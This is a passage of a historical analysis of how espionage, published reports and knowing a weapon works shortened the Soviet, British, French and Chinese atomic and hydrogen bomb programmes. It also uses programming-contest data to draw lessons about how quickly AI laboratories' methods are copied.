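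Oppenheimer's guess of about half a dozen physicists was close to the number Livermore needed twenty years later for the design alone, once the relevant physics was in the library. Most of the 3,000 people at Los Alamos were doing work that the experiment left out or producing knowledge that the later team could look up. Frank, who had approved the design, doubted that a country could get the bomb from a few stolen pages. He told audiences that blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would think understanding much harder to transfer.

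Some judgement may also have reached the team by post. MacKenzie's interviewees said that it takes experience to know which approximations to use in a calculation. If so, the anonymous designers who worked out the results of the team's tests were using the skill that the experiment was meant to exclude, and their written answers would have given the team some of its benefit, even though the rule against conversation stopped gestures and hints.

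MacKenzie and Spinardi also make concessions that bring them close to the experiment's conclusion. They accept that earlier programmes give newcomers useful information about how hard the task is, which is a form of existence knowledge, and that relevant skills can come from civilian nuclear power and ordinary military engineering. They also accept that there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that people prepared to take short cuts might build one reasonably quickly, as South Africa had to some extent done.

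Their argument is therefore strongest for advanced warheads, where decades of testing shaped the designers' judgement, and weak for the first crude bomb, which is what ends a copying lag. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, any future reinventors would also start out knowing that the weapon had worked. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions.

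### Seeing the answer and knowing that there is one

None of these cases compares people who could see a solution with similar people who couldn't. Programming contests come closer, because the organisers decide when entrants may read each other's code. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) uses a series of 19 contests on very hard computing problems, with nearly 46,000 entries. Entrants in the earlier contests could read all entries from the start, but in later ones the organisers withheld them for the first two days.

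Yin and Wang counted how often someone set a new record. They compared the opening days of the later contests, which were closed, with the same days of the fully open contests and with the later contests' own open phases. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases over the same interval.

Their explanation is that an entrant can beat a record either by designing a whole new solution or by improving one part of the best existing one. The second way is far easier, but only for someone who has the best solution. Suppose a program has ten parts, with four plausible methods for each, which makes about a million possible programs. An entrant who hears only that someone has reached a certain score knows that a program this good exists, but still has about a million candidates. An entrant who can read the winning code can try all 30 programs that differ from it in a single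 part in an afternoon.

In the same model, the chance that the next attempt sets a record falls roughly as 1/ln *n* for whoever holds the leading solution and roughly as 1/*n* for everyone else, where *n* is the number of attempts so far. Between the hundredth attempt and the ten-thousandth, the leader's chance halves, while the others' chance falls a hundredfold. Yin and Wang found a similar gap in closed data-science contests, where record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate while the rate for other entrants fell about as fast as predicted. Talent may explain some of that gap, since record holders tend to be better at the task.

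The figure of 2.3 also needs careful interpretation because it counts records regardless of size, so an open contest full of small tweaks could score well without getting much further. The organisers didn't assign contests to be open or closed at random. In the comparison within contests, the open phase always came second, when entrants could draw on two days of one another's work at once, though records also tend to get harder to set as a contest goes on. The figure also doesn't measure the effect of knowing only that a better solution exists. Measuring that would require comparing entrants who saw only the leading score with entrants who saw nothing, but Yin and Wang give a single figure for the whole closed phase.

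The researchers expect the same pattern in AI, where a laboratory that keeps its best methods private can go on refining them while others need larger advances to overtake it. The contests are an extreme case because anyone who can read a winning program can run it immediately. Rivals can learn more from a commercial AI model that customers can use but not inspect than from a score alone, but less than they could from its code.

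## The Soviet atomic bomb and what espionage added

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. By then its scientists had received almost every kind of help a follower can get: proof that the weapon worked, an official American account of the project, about 10,000 pages from spies, and uranium and specialists from Germany. The help arrived at different times and affected different parts of the work, so the effect of each kind can be roughly distinguished.

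### Eight years from the first stolen report

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that an atomic bomb was possible and might take two or three years to build. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that John Cairncross, a British official with access to secret war files, sent Moscow a summary that September. Nobody there acted on it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that information this good was a trap.

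The Americans received the report that summer and at first made no better use of it. The head of their uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

Stalin ordered a research project on 28 September 1942, after intelligence arrived about German work on a bomb. Officials had first consulted several scientists, but didn't tell them about the intelligence, according to The New York Review of Books. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge and struggled to recruit people during the war. In 1943 the project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Holloway estimates that it employed a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima,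 Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way, compared with a peak of about 125,000 on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme.

| The clock starts when | Soviet time to first test | American time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| The MAUD findings arrive (both in 1941) | Nearly 8 years | About 4 years |
| The bomb gets top priority (August 1945; September 1942) | 4 years | 2 years 10 months |
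| The first reactor runs (December 1946; December 1942) | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months |

The American and Soviet governments had much the same information in 1941, so differences in information can't explain why the Soviet Union took twice as long to build a bomb. It was fighting for survival and put almost no resources into the project for four years.

Even after making the bomb its top priority, the Soviet Union took over a year longer to build one than the United States had, despite having the American design. This counts against Gerschenkron's idea that latecomers build faster. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no country since has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took. However, the Soviet Union started from a much worse position than the United States. The war had killed 26 or 27 million of its people and devastated its western regions,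 and it had very little uranium.

### Knowing that it worked

Soviet leaders knew a lot about the American project before Hiroshima. Kurchatov first saw the MAUD report late in 1942, and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In summer 1945 agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July. Yet the leaders felt no urgency, according to a Carnegie Corporation account of Holloway's book (1995), and a KGB officer later attributed this to Beria's doubts.

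Hesitation was reasonable because a government could spend heavily and still get no weapon. Ord compares the decision to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. Before 1945, nobody knew whether building a bomb would take years or decades. Good physicists had doubts too. Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German project, was a prisoner in an English country house when the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima at six in the evening. He dismissed the story as some dilettante's mistake and accepted it only after the nine o'clock news.

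Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, calls the certainty that a bomb could be made to work an "incalculable advantage" for the Soviet Union. But the effect of that certainty is hard to separate from the effect of everything else Stalin learned in August 1945. The bomb was more destructive than his advisers had expected, the Americans had been willing to use it on a city, and he believed they would now use it to put political pressure on him. Hiroshima therefore raised the value of having a bomb as well as the odds of getting one. The end of the war also freed people and factories, although Germany's surrender in May had not been enough to start a crash programme. Whichever of these factors mattered most, they shortened the delay before the crash programme began, but we don't know how long Stalin would have waited without them.

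Soviet reactor research is a clearer example of a rival benefiting from knowing that something could be done. In 1940 Soviet physicists calculated that a reactor would not run on natural uranium and would need enriched fuel, which nobody could yet produce. But they had considered only one way of arranging the uranium. In 1943 spies reported that the British and Americans were working on reactors that used natural uranium. The Soviet physicists reexamined the problem and, Ord says, found a workable arrangement almost immediately.

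Unlike the rival in the five-route example, the Soviet physicists didn't have the right route on their list. They learned from the spies' report that the list must be incomplete, and this was enough for them to find the missing route. They could do this only because they were already good enough to solve the problem once they knew it had a solution.

### The Smyth Report

Within a week of Hiroshima the US government published a detailed official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it largely for security. Tens of thousands of former employees were about to go home, and he couldn't keep all of them quiet. A published report would set out what they could discuss, and he could then prosecute anyone who said more. The report described how the Americans had separated isotopes, built reactors and made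 plutonium, but left out the design of the plutonium bomb.

Groves thought the most technical secrets were the valuable ones, while his critics thought a general outline of the American programme would save a rival time. Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes at length, sides mostly with the critics. In his view, the report gave the Soviets a guide to isotope separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer for the thousands of engineers drafted into the project. Its omissions also hinted at which methods probably didn't work. Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the Soviets because their spies had already told them most of it, and that they used it mainly to confirm the spies' information.

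They can both be right, because the spies' papers and the Smyth Report had different readers. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues that he had papers from spies, so he suggested promising lines of research as his own ideas, and they pursued them. This gave him a reputation for remarkable intuition. Some scientists assumed that another secret group was working on the same problems. An engineer at a uranium plant would never see the spies' papers, but he could keep the Smyth Report on his desk and learn from it what Kurchatov, for whom it was confirmation, already knew.

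The censors also accidentally revealed to Soviet readers that reactor poisoning, which can stall a reactor, was an important problem. They removed a sentence about it from the second printing, and the Soviet readers noticed the deletion when they compared the two printings line by line.

### What the spies supplied

The best-known spies were at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist refugee, arrived with a British mission in August 1944. Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate, was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. David Greenglass worked at Los Alamos as a machinist. Elsewhere, Russell McNutt supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, handed over reactor data and tiny samples of material. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* counts fewer than one in a thousand of the project's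 employees as Soviet spies.

Groves's security staff read mail and listened to telephone calls, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). Ord estimates that important ideas leaked from the British and American programmes about two months to two years after the breakthrough.

Three things that the spies sent were especially useful:

- In March 1943 Soviet scientists learned that a reactor would make plutonium, and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. This was route knowledge. An American journal had published a paper in 1940 on the element that decays into plutonium, but the Soviets noticed it only after the spies had drawn their attention to the subject.
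- After Fuchs reached Los Alamos, they learned of a property of plutonium that rules out the simpler of the two wartime bomb types. They had no plutonium, so they couldn't have measured this for themselves.
- In 1945 they received the design of the American plutonium bomb from two separate spies. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied it because they were under pressure to be quick.

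The second copy of the design repeated the first, but it was valuable because it came from an independent source, which made it much less likely that the design was a trick. Beria worried that the stolen information might have been planted. He didn't trust the scientists either, and they had reason to think they would be shot if the test failed. Just after the explosion in 1949, he drove to find a physicist who had watched an American test three years earlier and asked whether this one had looked the same.

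The Soviet physicists could judge the intelligence they were reading. Before the German invasion, two of them, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of material rather than tons. They started from an openly published article by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Birmingham, whose own work from the same article had led to the MAUD committee. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that outside knowledge is most useful to those who already work in the field.

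The Soviets gained much less from people than from documents. Two of the spies, George Koval and Oscar Seborer, eventually moved to the Soviet Union, but distrust limited their usefulness. Most of the tacit knowledge at Los Alamos therefore did not reach the Soviet laboratories, which had to develop their own.

### Uranium and plutonium

A bomb needs both a design and fissile material, so the first test has to wait for whichever takes longer. Suppose the plutonium takes four years, and the design takes three years with stolen plans but five without them. The stolen plans save two years of design work but bring the test forward by only one year. If the design would have taken four years without them, they would not bring the test forward at all.

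Most of the American effort went into producing uranium and plutonium. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for about 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, accounted for only about 4%. Spending is a poor measure of difficulty, since a few brilliant people can be scarce without being expensive, but it shows how much work remained for a country that already had the bomb's drawings.

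The Soviet Union's first obstacle was uranium. Groves had bought up nearly all of the world's known supply, mainly from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the Soviets had barely prospected for uranium and didn't know where they would get it. The best ore in American hands was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1% or 2%. The Soviets had some luck in 1945, when Khariton and a colleague tracked down 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov said it saved them a year on their first reactor. In 1946 they found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, and by 1951 about 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

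The table of clocks supports this. The Americans had a reactor running three months after they gave the bomb top priority, while the Soviets took sixteen months. This thirteen-month difference accounts for almost all of the extra time the Soviet crash programme took. The Americans were faster partly because their physicists had spent years on reactors before September 1942, but Kurchatov could not have gone much faster without uranium.

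The Soviets then had trouble producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Holloway says that they had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. Their uranium enrichment plants did even worse. Fuchs and Hall had supplied technical reports on enrichment, and McNutt had supplied plans of an American plant, but the Soviets produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, six years after the Americans had done so. If the plants had worked sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler uranium type.

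Kurchatov had expected a bomb in 1947, but the work took two years longer, even though he had better information about the American design than almost anyone outside the United States.

The design still mattered. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that it partly defeated Groves's attempt to corner the uranium market. The poor Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium, but producing enough enriched uranium from it for a bomb would have been slow and costly. The Soviets therefore depended on plutonium, and a plutonium bomb is much harder to design than a uranium one. The paper concludes that controls on information and controls on materials work best together.

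### How much time did espionage save?

The historians Holloway and Gordin disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet programme. Ord says the saving is often put at one to two years, and cites the historian Richard Rhodes for the two-year figure. CIA analysts also held a view, until at least 1950.

| Who | Time saved | Reasoning | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holloway | 2 to 3 years | Soviet science and engineering could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 | An informed judgement with no calculation behind it |
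| Rhodes | About 2 years | Spies revealed the plutonium route in March 1943, not August 1945 | The dates are good, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them |
| Gordin | Perhaps none | Checking the stolen data took a great deal of work | The checking is well documented, but its net cost isn't |
| CIA | None | Lack of uranium cancelled out any benefit | Based on a large error about uranium |

Holloway wrote in 1994 that "the best estimates" pointed to a Soviet bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage. He cites the quality of Soviet physics, radiochemistry and engineering, which is good evidence that the Soviets would have succeeded without spies, but not of the year. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes his figure as apparently a subjective guess, though one from the person who had studied the programme most thoroughly in English.

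Rhodes overestimates the value of an early start. The Soviets learned about plutonium 29 months sooner than they would have from the American announcements, but throughout that time they had a small laboratory and hardly any uranium. Their work in that time might have taken only a few months in 1946.

Gordin thinks it is an open question whether using the spies' material was faster for the Soviets than working everything out themselves, because they checked it, rechecked it and adapted it to their own conditions. He grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, which seems right. Checking was certainly easier in the case of the property of plutonium that ruled out the simple bomb. Without the spies, the Soviets couldn't have discovered the problem until their own reactor had made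 some plutonium, after December 1946, and by then they might have spent a year or more on a design that could not work.

Espionage seems most likely to have saved the Soviet Union one or two years, but no evidence rules out zero or three. Without it, the Soviet lag would probably have been five or six years.

Espionage can also be useful by making the date of a first bomb more predictable, even if the average expected date stays the same. If, hypothetically, the Soviets would have tested a bomb sometime between 1949 and 1955 without the stolen design, but could count on 1949 or 1950 with it, the design would have given them a date they could plan around. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. If so, a delay of even a year or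 two might have changed when the Korean War began, or whether it did.

Irving Kaufman, the judge who sentenced the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death, blamed them for the Korean War. As Brow quotes him, he said that they had given the Soviets the bomb "years before our best scientists predicted". That doesn't show how much time the spies saved, because the American forecasts were bad and the Soviets could have beaten them without any spies.

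### Why American forecasts were wrong

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, Manhattan Project physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
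| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, Manhattan Project physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, and perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |

Nobody in the table expected a Soviet bomb as early as 1949. In December 1945, Senator Arthur Vandenberg had suggested it would take two years, which was too short, but within six months he had moved to five. According to War on the Rocks, Truman thought the Soviets would never build one.

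The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate as its analysts did more work, gradually moving from a range of 1950 to 1953 to the end of that range. The July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which the Atomic Archive reproduces, called mid-1950 only "remotely possible". The analysts repeated the mid-1953 forecast five days before the Soviet test. Burr found, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, that they gave it again three days before Truman announced the test.

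The analysts' main error was to rely on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little uranium. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year, and the only use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal. From these shipments, the analysts calculated that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. This was far more than the surveys allowed for, and they trusted the surveys. Steury suggests that they had scientific backgrounds and may have been uncomfortable with evidence from secret agents.

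Steury also thinks the analysts were wrong to use the American project as a timetable, because it made no allowance for spies, German scientists, the Smyth Report or the knowledge that a bomb was possible. But the timetable would have worked well with the right starting date. In June 1947 the analysts assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had just reached the point the Americans had reached in December 1942, when their first reactor ran. The Americans had needed another 31 months to get a bomb, so the analysts put the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, and 31 months from then is July 1949. That the timetable would have been so accurate was partly luck, since the Soviets lost time to poor ore and a broken reactor and gained time from the stolen design.

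According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the analysts also tracked Soviet production of heavy water, which some reactors need. They didn't know that the Soviets were making their plutonium in a graphite reactor, which needs no heavy water.

Groves was right that uranium, damaged heavy industry and the demands of the civilian economy would slow the Soviets down. But Gordin argues that he missed Stalin's ability to impose the project on an impoverished country and take factories from the rest of Eastern Europe. Groves also knew about his own near-monopoly of uranium, a closely guarded secret. The people who knew the most secrets tended to forecast the longest wait for a Soviet bomb, while most outsiders, who had no idea that uranium would be a problem, came closer to the truth. None of the forecasters explicitly allowed for Soviet spying, though Groves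 knew more about it than the others.

Many forecasters also did not specify what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean the time to a reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile. People who predicted five years in 1945 were still predicting five years in 1948. Because the forecasters seemed to agree, policymakers trusted the forecasts more than the reasoning justified.

### Britain, France and China

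The British case suggests that experienced people were not what a follower needed most. British physicists had written the MAUD report, and a British mission had worked at Los Alamos. Fuchs stayed there until August 1946 and then went to work at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. Britain could therefore consult him directly for several years, while the Soviet Union had only his reports. Yet Britain didn't test a bomb until October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test and three years after the Soviet one.

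Britain might have taken even longer without experienced people, so the comparison doesn't show that they were of little use. But their experience could not replace the plants that make fissile material, or a government willing to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. A lag counted from 1945 also includes any time a government spends deciding to begin.

France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, about 15 and 19 years after the Americans. From August 1945 every country knew that the bomb worked and could read the Smyth Report, so neither that knowledge nor the report can explain why the Soviet Union took four years and China nineteen. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years. He was wrong about the Soviet Union, but France and China took about that long.

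## The hydrogen bomb in five countries

Most of the work on a first atomic bomb went into producing uranium and plutonium, but countries that wanted a hydrogen bomb lacked a key idea about its design. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms (fission). A hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones, and needs a fission bomb to start the process. All five countries that tested hydrogen bombs between 1952 and 1968 already had fission bombs, but none could make a hydrogen bomb of almost unlimited power until someone worked out how to arrange its parts.

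The American physicist Edward Teller had pursued a hydrogen bomb design called the Super since 1942. In January 1950 President Truman publicly committed the United States to building a hydrogen bomb. Within months, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that the Super was hopeless. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed a two-stage design, now called the Teller–Ulam idea. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952 in an experimental device called Mike, which was far too heavy to use as a weapon.

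Later states could know that a hydrogen bomb worked, but the United States kept the idea behind it secret. Of all weapons, the hydrogen bomb comes closest to showing how much it helps rivals to know that a weapon exists when what they need to copy is a compact idea.

### Two clocks

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Years after the American test | Years after its own fission bomb |
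|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 15.8 | 8.5 |

The fourth column shows the copying lag. All the dates except that of the Soviet two-stage test appear in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008), which is based on the memories of Pierre Billaud, who ran the laboratory that designed France's bombs. The paper gives August 1953 for the Soviet Union, which would cut the Soviet lag to nine months.

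That August, the Soviet Union tested the Sloika, a single-stage bomb about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Americans have usually denied that it was a true hydrogen bomb, because its power could not be increased almost without limit. In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out that American officials also had political reasons to play it down. They quote the American weapons designer Carson Mark, who was happy to call it a hydrogen bomb. But the Sloika wasn't a copy of Mike. In *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the physicist Hans Bethe compared corresponding American and Soviet designs and found a gap of three years.

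The British date is also open to dispute. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, questions newspaper reports of the 1957 tests, noting that one appeared sooner than was physically possible. If Britain's first real success came only at the end of that year, its lag would be about five years.

For three of the countries, historians can also date the idea. Teller and Ulam wrote their joint report in March 1951, about 20 months before Mike. Soviet designers found the same principle in March or April 1954, about 20 months before their own test. A French engineer found it in early April 1967, about 17 months before France's test. The time from idea to test hardly varied. Nearly all of the difference between the Soviet lag of three years and the French lag of almost sixteen came from how long each country took to find the idea.

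### Did the Soviets find the idea themselves?

Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, wrote a secret history of the American project in May 1952. He thought that the Teller–Ulam idea had come from a series of accidents, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had followed a similar course. When the Soviets tested a two-stage bomb three years later, many Americans suspected a leak. They have proposed Klaus Fuchs, radioactive fallout and an unidentified spy as possible sources.

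Fuchs left Los Alamos in mid-1946, more than four years before Teller and Ulam had their idea, so he could report only on the earlier work. Bethe argued that such reports would have misled the Soviets, since every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong. Teller replied that the old and new designs were not so different, and that Fuchs had worked on a scheme containing an early version of one of the later principles. Both men had an interest in the answer, because if Fuchs had given away something valuable, Robert Oppenheimer and others who had resisted a crash programme might have squandered an American lead.

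The Soviet archives partly support each of them. Goncharov, one of the bomb's designers, wrote in his 1996 article *The Race Accelerates* that Fuchs did deliver the scheme Teller had in mind, but that the Soviets thought it more complicated than an alternative, made it a backup and never analysed it. The stolen scheme was of little use to them because they had no reason to think it was the important clue. American scientists returned to the same scheme in October 1949 and used it in planning a 1951 test, and Teller drew on the design of that test for the final idea.

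The Soviets also worked on their own version of the Super until December 1953, three years after the Americans had learned that theirs would fail. Documents stolen before the pioneer has succeeded can lead a rival to pursue a design that doesn't work. But the Soviets had their own reasons to study the Super, so we can't tell how much of their effort was due to Fuchs.

Fuchs had more effect on when the Soviets started. Spies' reports of American work prompted the first Soviet inquiry in 1945, and documents from Fuchs led to the first government resolutions in 1948. These brought in a group that included Andrei Sakharov, later the best-known of the designers, but the government asked only for a check on whether such a bomb was feasible. It ordered one in February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, when nobody in either country knew how to build it. Goncharov's *Beginnings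 of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* concludes that espionage helped the early theoretical work but that many important ideas were Soviet.

The fallout hypothesis comes from Hirsch and Mathews (1990), who argue in *The H-Bomb* that debris from the Mike test, which drifted around the world, contained isotopes that could have shown a competent laboratory what was new about the design. Bethe told them that the Soviets could "definitely" have benefited. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, a senior government science adviser, had worried about this before the test, and Bush had urged the government to postpone it.

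Analysts could learn a lot from fallout. In 1953 a committee under Bethe used debris from the Sloika to establish that it was not a two-stage bomb. Bethe also recalled British scientists telling him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris the Americans gave them from the 1955 Soviet test. Britain held its own test 18 months after that one, in May 1957, and other countries took about as long to get from idea to test. Still, the British scientists' account is secondhand and relies on Bethe's memory.

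None of it shows that the Soviets did the same with Mike. Bethe admitted that he couldn't prove it, and Hirsch and Mathews say that they don't know. Mark doubted that the Soviets could have deduced the design from debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*.

A Soviet physics journal translated the Hirsch and Mathews article in 1991 to provoke a reply from the country's weapon designers. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, and Yuri Smirnov rejected Western claims about the hydrogen bomb in a lecture described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Soviet scientists speak out*. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) gave the journal a full reply in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, after the government had lifted some restrictions. Khariton was scientific head of the main weapons centre from 1946 to 1992. Few people knew more about the subject, but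 his denial alone shouldn't settle the matter, because few had a stronger interest in the credit.

Dated documents are better evidence. Goncharov's account gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1949 | Sakharov states the general notion of a two-stage bomb, but not how to make one |
| 1952, before Mike | Some designers begin to look for a way |
| December 1952 | Beria tells the designers that the Americans have tested a device of the Sloika type |
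| November 1953 | The government orders a more powerful single-stage bomb |
| December 1953 | The designers decide to abandon their version of the Super |
| January 1954 | Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich sketch a two-stage bomb without the crucial principle |
| 1 March 1954 | The United States tests another very powerful hydrogen bomb, Bravo |
| March–April 1954 | The designers find the principle |

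This sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Soviets worked out the secret from Mike's debris. A month after the test, Beria seems to have thought that the Americans had built something like the Sloika. A year after the test, the Soviet government committed to a design that its scientists soon realised was unpromising. Two months later, two of the best physicists in the programme wrote a memorandum on two-stage bombs that missed the key idea.

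Goncharov attributes the breakthrough to Bravo. Before that test, the Soviet designers doubted that a two-stage bomb would work and had lost their enthusiasm for it. Reports of the explosion convinced them that an effective method existed. It could not be the Super, which they had just ruled out, or an enlarged Sloika, so, Goncharov writes, "The only thing left was a two-stage scheme." They worked out how to make one work within about two months.

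Likewise, if the pioneer in the five-route example demonstrated the technology after the rival had ruled out four routes, the rival would know that the fifth works. Mike had less effect than Bravo because in 1952 the Soviets still believed in two other designs.

The third suggested leak is a spy. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) relays a report that a book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman blamed an agent at Los Alamos, and that historians thought the case sketchy but worth investigating. Wellerstein and Geist find nothing in the declassified Soviet documents to support the claim. Even after the Soviets had their own two-stage design, they weren't sure that American bombs used the same principle, which would be odd if they had stolen it. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Soviet security services would probably have claimed credit for the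 theft to discredit Sakharov after he became a dissident. This argument is weaker, because intelligence services also keep quiet about old sources.

Wellerstein and Geist also suggest that the Soviets reached the idea by improving the Sloika, a bomb that the Americans never built. The designers had spent years trying to make the Sloika more powerful and knew exactly what limited it. The second stage in the sketch of January 1954 is essentially a Sloika.

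The evidence favours Soviet reinvention without the American design, though Russian authorities chose which documents to release and Goncharov had worked on the bomb himself. Some help from Bravo's debris can't be ruled out, since Goncharov says only that the designers studied "all the available information". The reinvention was also not strictly independent, because the Soviets knew from the American tests that there was a working design to find. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, thought they would very probably have taken much longer if the United States had never tested.

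### China in under three years, France in over eight

China tested a hydrogen bomb 2.7 years after its first fission bomb, while France took 8.5 years. But their first hydrogen bomb tests were only 14 months apart, coming 14.6 and 15.8 years after the American Mike test.

The second clock starts when a country tests a fission bomb, but the country may start work on a hydrogen bomb earlier or later. Billaud and Journé mention in passing that China had put a lot of effort into the hydrogen bomb from the beginning of its nuclear programme, so some of the search had probably taken place before the clock started. If China had tested its fission bomb when France did, in February 1960, and everything else had stayed the same, its time by this clock would have been 7.3 years.

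How the Chinese found the idea is much less clear. *Brainpower Matters* (2019), a blog post, names the physicist Yu Min as the idea's Chinese inventor. Bethe called China's speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution". China made the hydrogen bomb a priority early, which explains why the Chinese were looking for the idea but not how they found it. They could also have learned something from other countries' tests.

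France is much better documented. Its lag divides roughly as follows:

| Period | Years | What France was doing |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 to February 1960 | 7.3 | Working towards a fission bomb |
| February 1960 to January 1966 | 5.9 | Improving fission weapons, with little work on a hydrogen bomb |
| January 1966 to April 1967 | 1.2 | Searching for the idea under orders from the president |
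| April 1967 to August 1968 | 1.4 | Turning the idea into a test |

After 1960 the French weapon scientists wanted to go straight on to a hydrogen bomb, but the defence ministry refused to pay for the research. It was worried about the cost of the war in Algeria and of conventional weapons, and thought fission warheads were good enough for the bombers and missiles it was planning. President Charles de Gaulle accepted this. In July 1962, when a minister suggested that 1970 was a long way off for a hydrogen bomb, de Gaulle replied that such things take a lot of time.

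De Gaulle changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb in 1965, when he realised that China might get one first. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968, asking, "Are we going to let the Chinese get ahead of us?" France had known for over a decade that hydrogen bombs worked, but it started a serious search only because it might become the only nuclear power without one.

The French designers had several advantages over the Americans of the late 1940s, including powerful American computers and a rough idea of the size, weight and yield of the American weapons at NATO bases in Europe. But Billaud says the information about the weapons was so cryptic that the designers didn't know what to do with it. They started with the same sort of mistaken design as earlier programmes. France also made no organised effort to study fallout from other countries' tests, which Billaud regretted.

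The French found the idea about 15 months after de Gaulle gave the order. The Americans had taken about 13 months from Truman's order to the Teller–Ulam report, without knowing that a solution existed. Physicists in both countries had already thought about the problem for years, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that knowing a solution existed shortened the French search. However, Bethe wrote that the American calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to abandon the hydrogen bomb, whereas the French could fail twenty times in a row and still be sure that an answer existed.

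The French discovery also weakens Bethe's reason for suspecting a leak to the Soviets. Michel Carayol, the engineer who found the idea in 1967, followed a different path from Ulam's. It began when a colleague noticed an effect he couldn't explain in computer results. Luck may have played a part in both discoveries, but it came in different forms, and a competent team has many chances to be lucky if it keeps looking.

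### A hint from London

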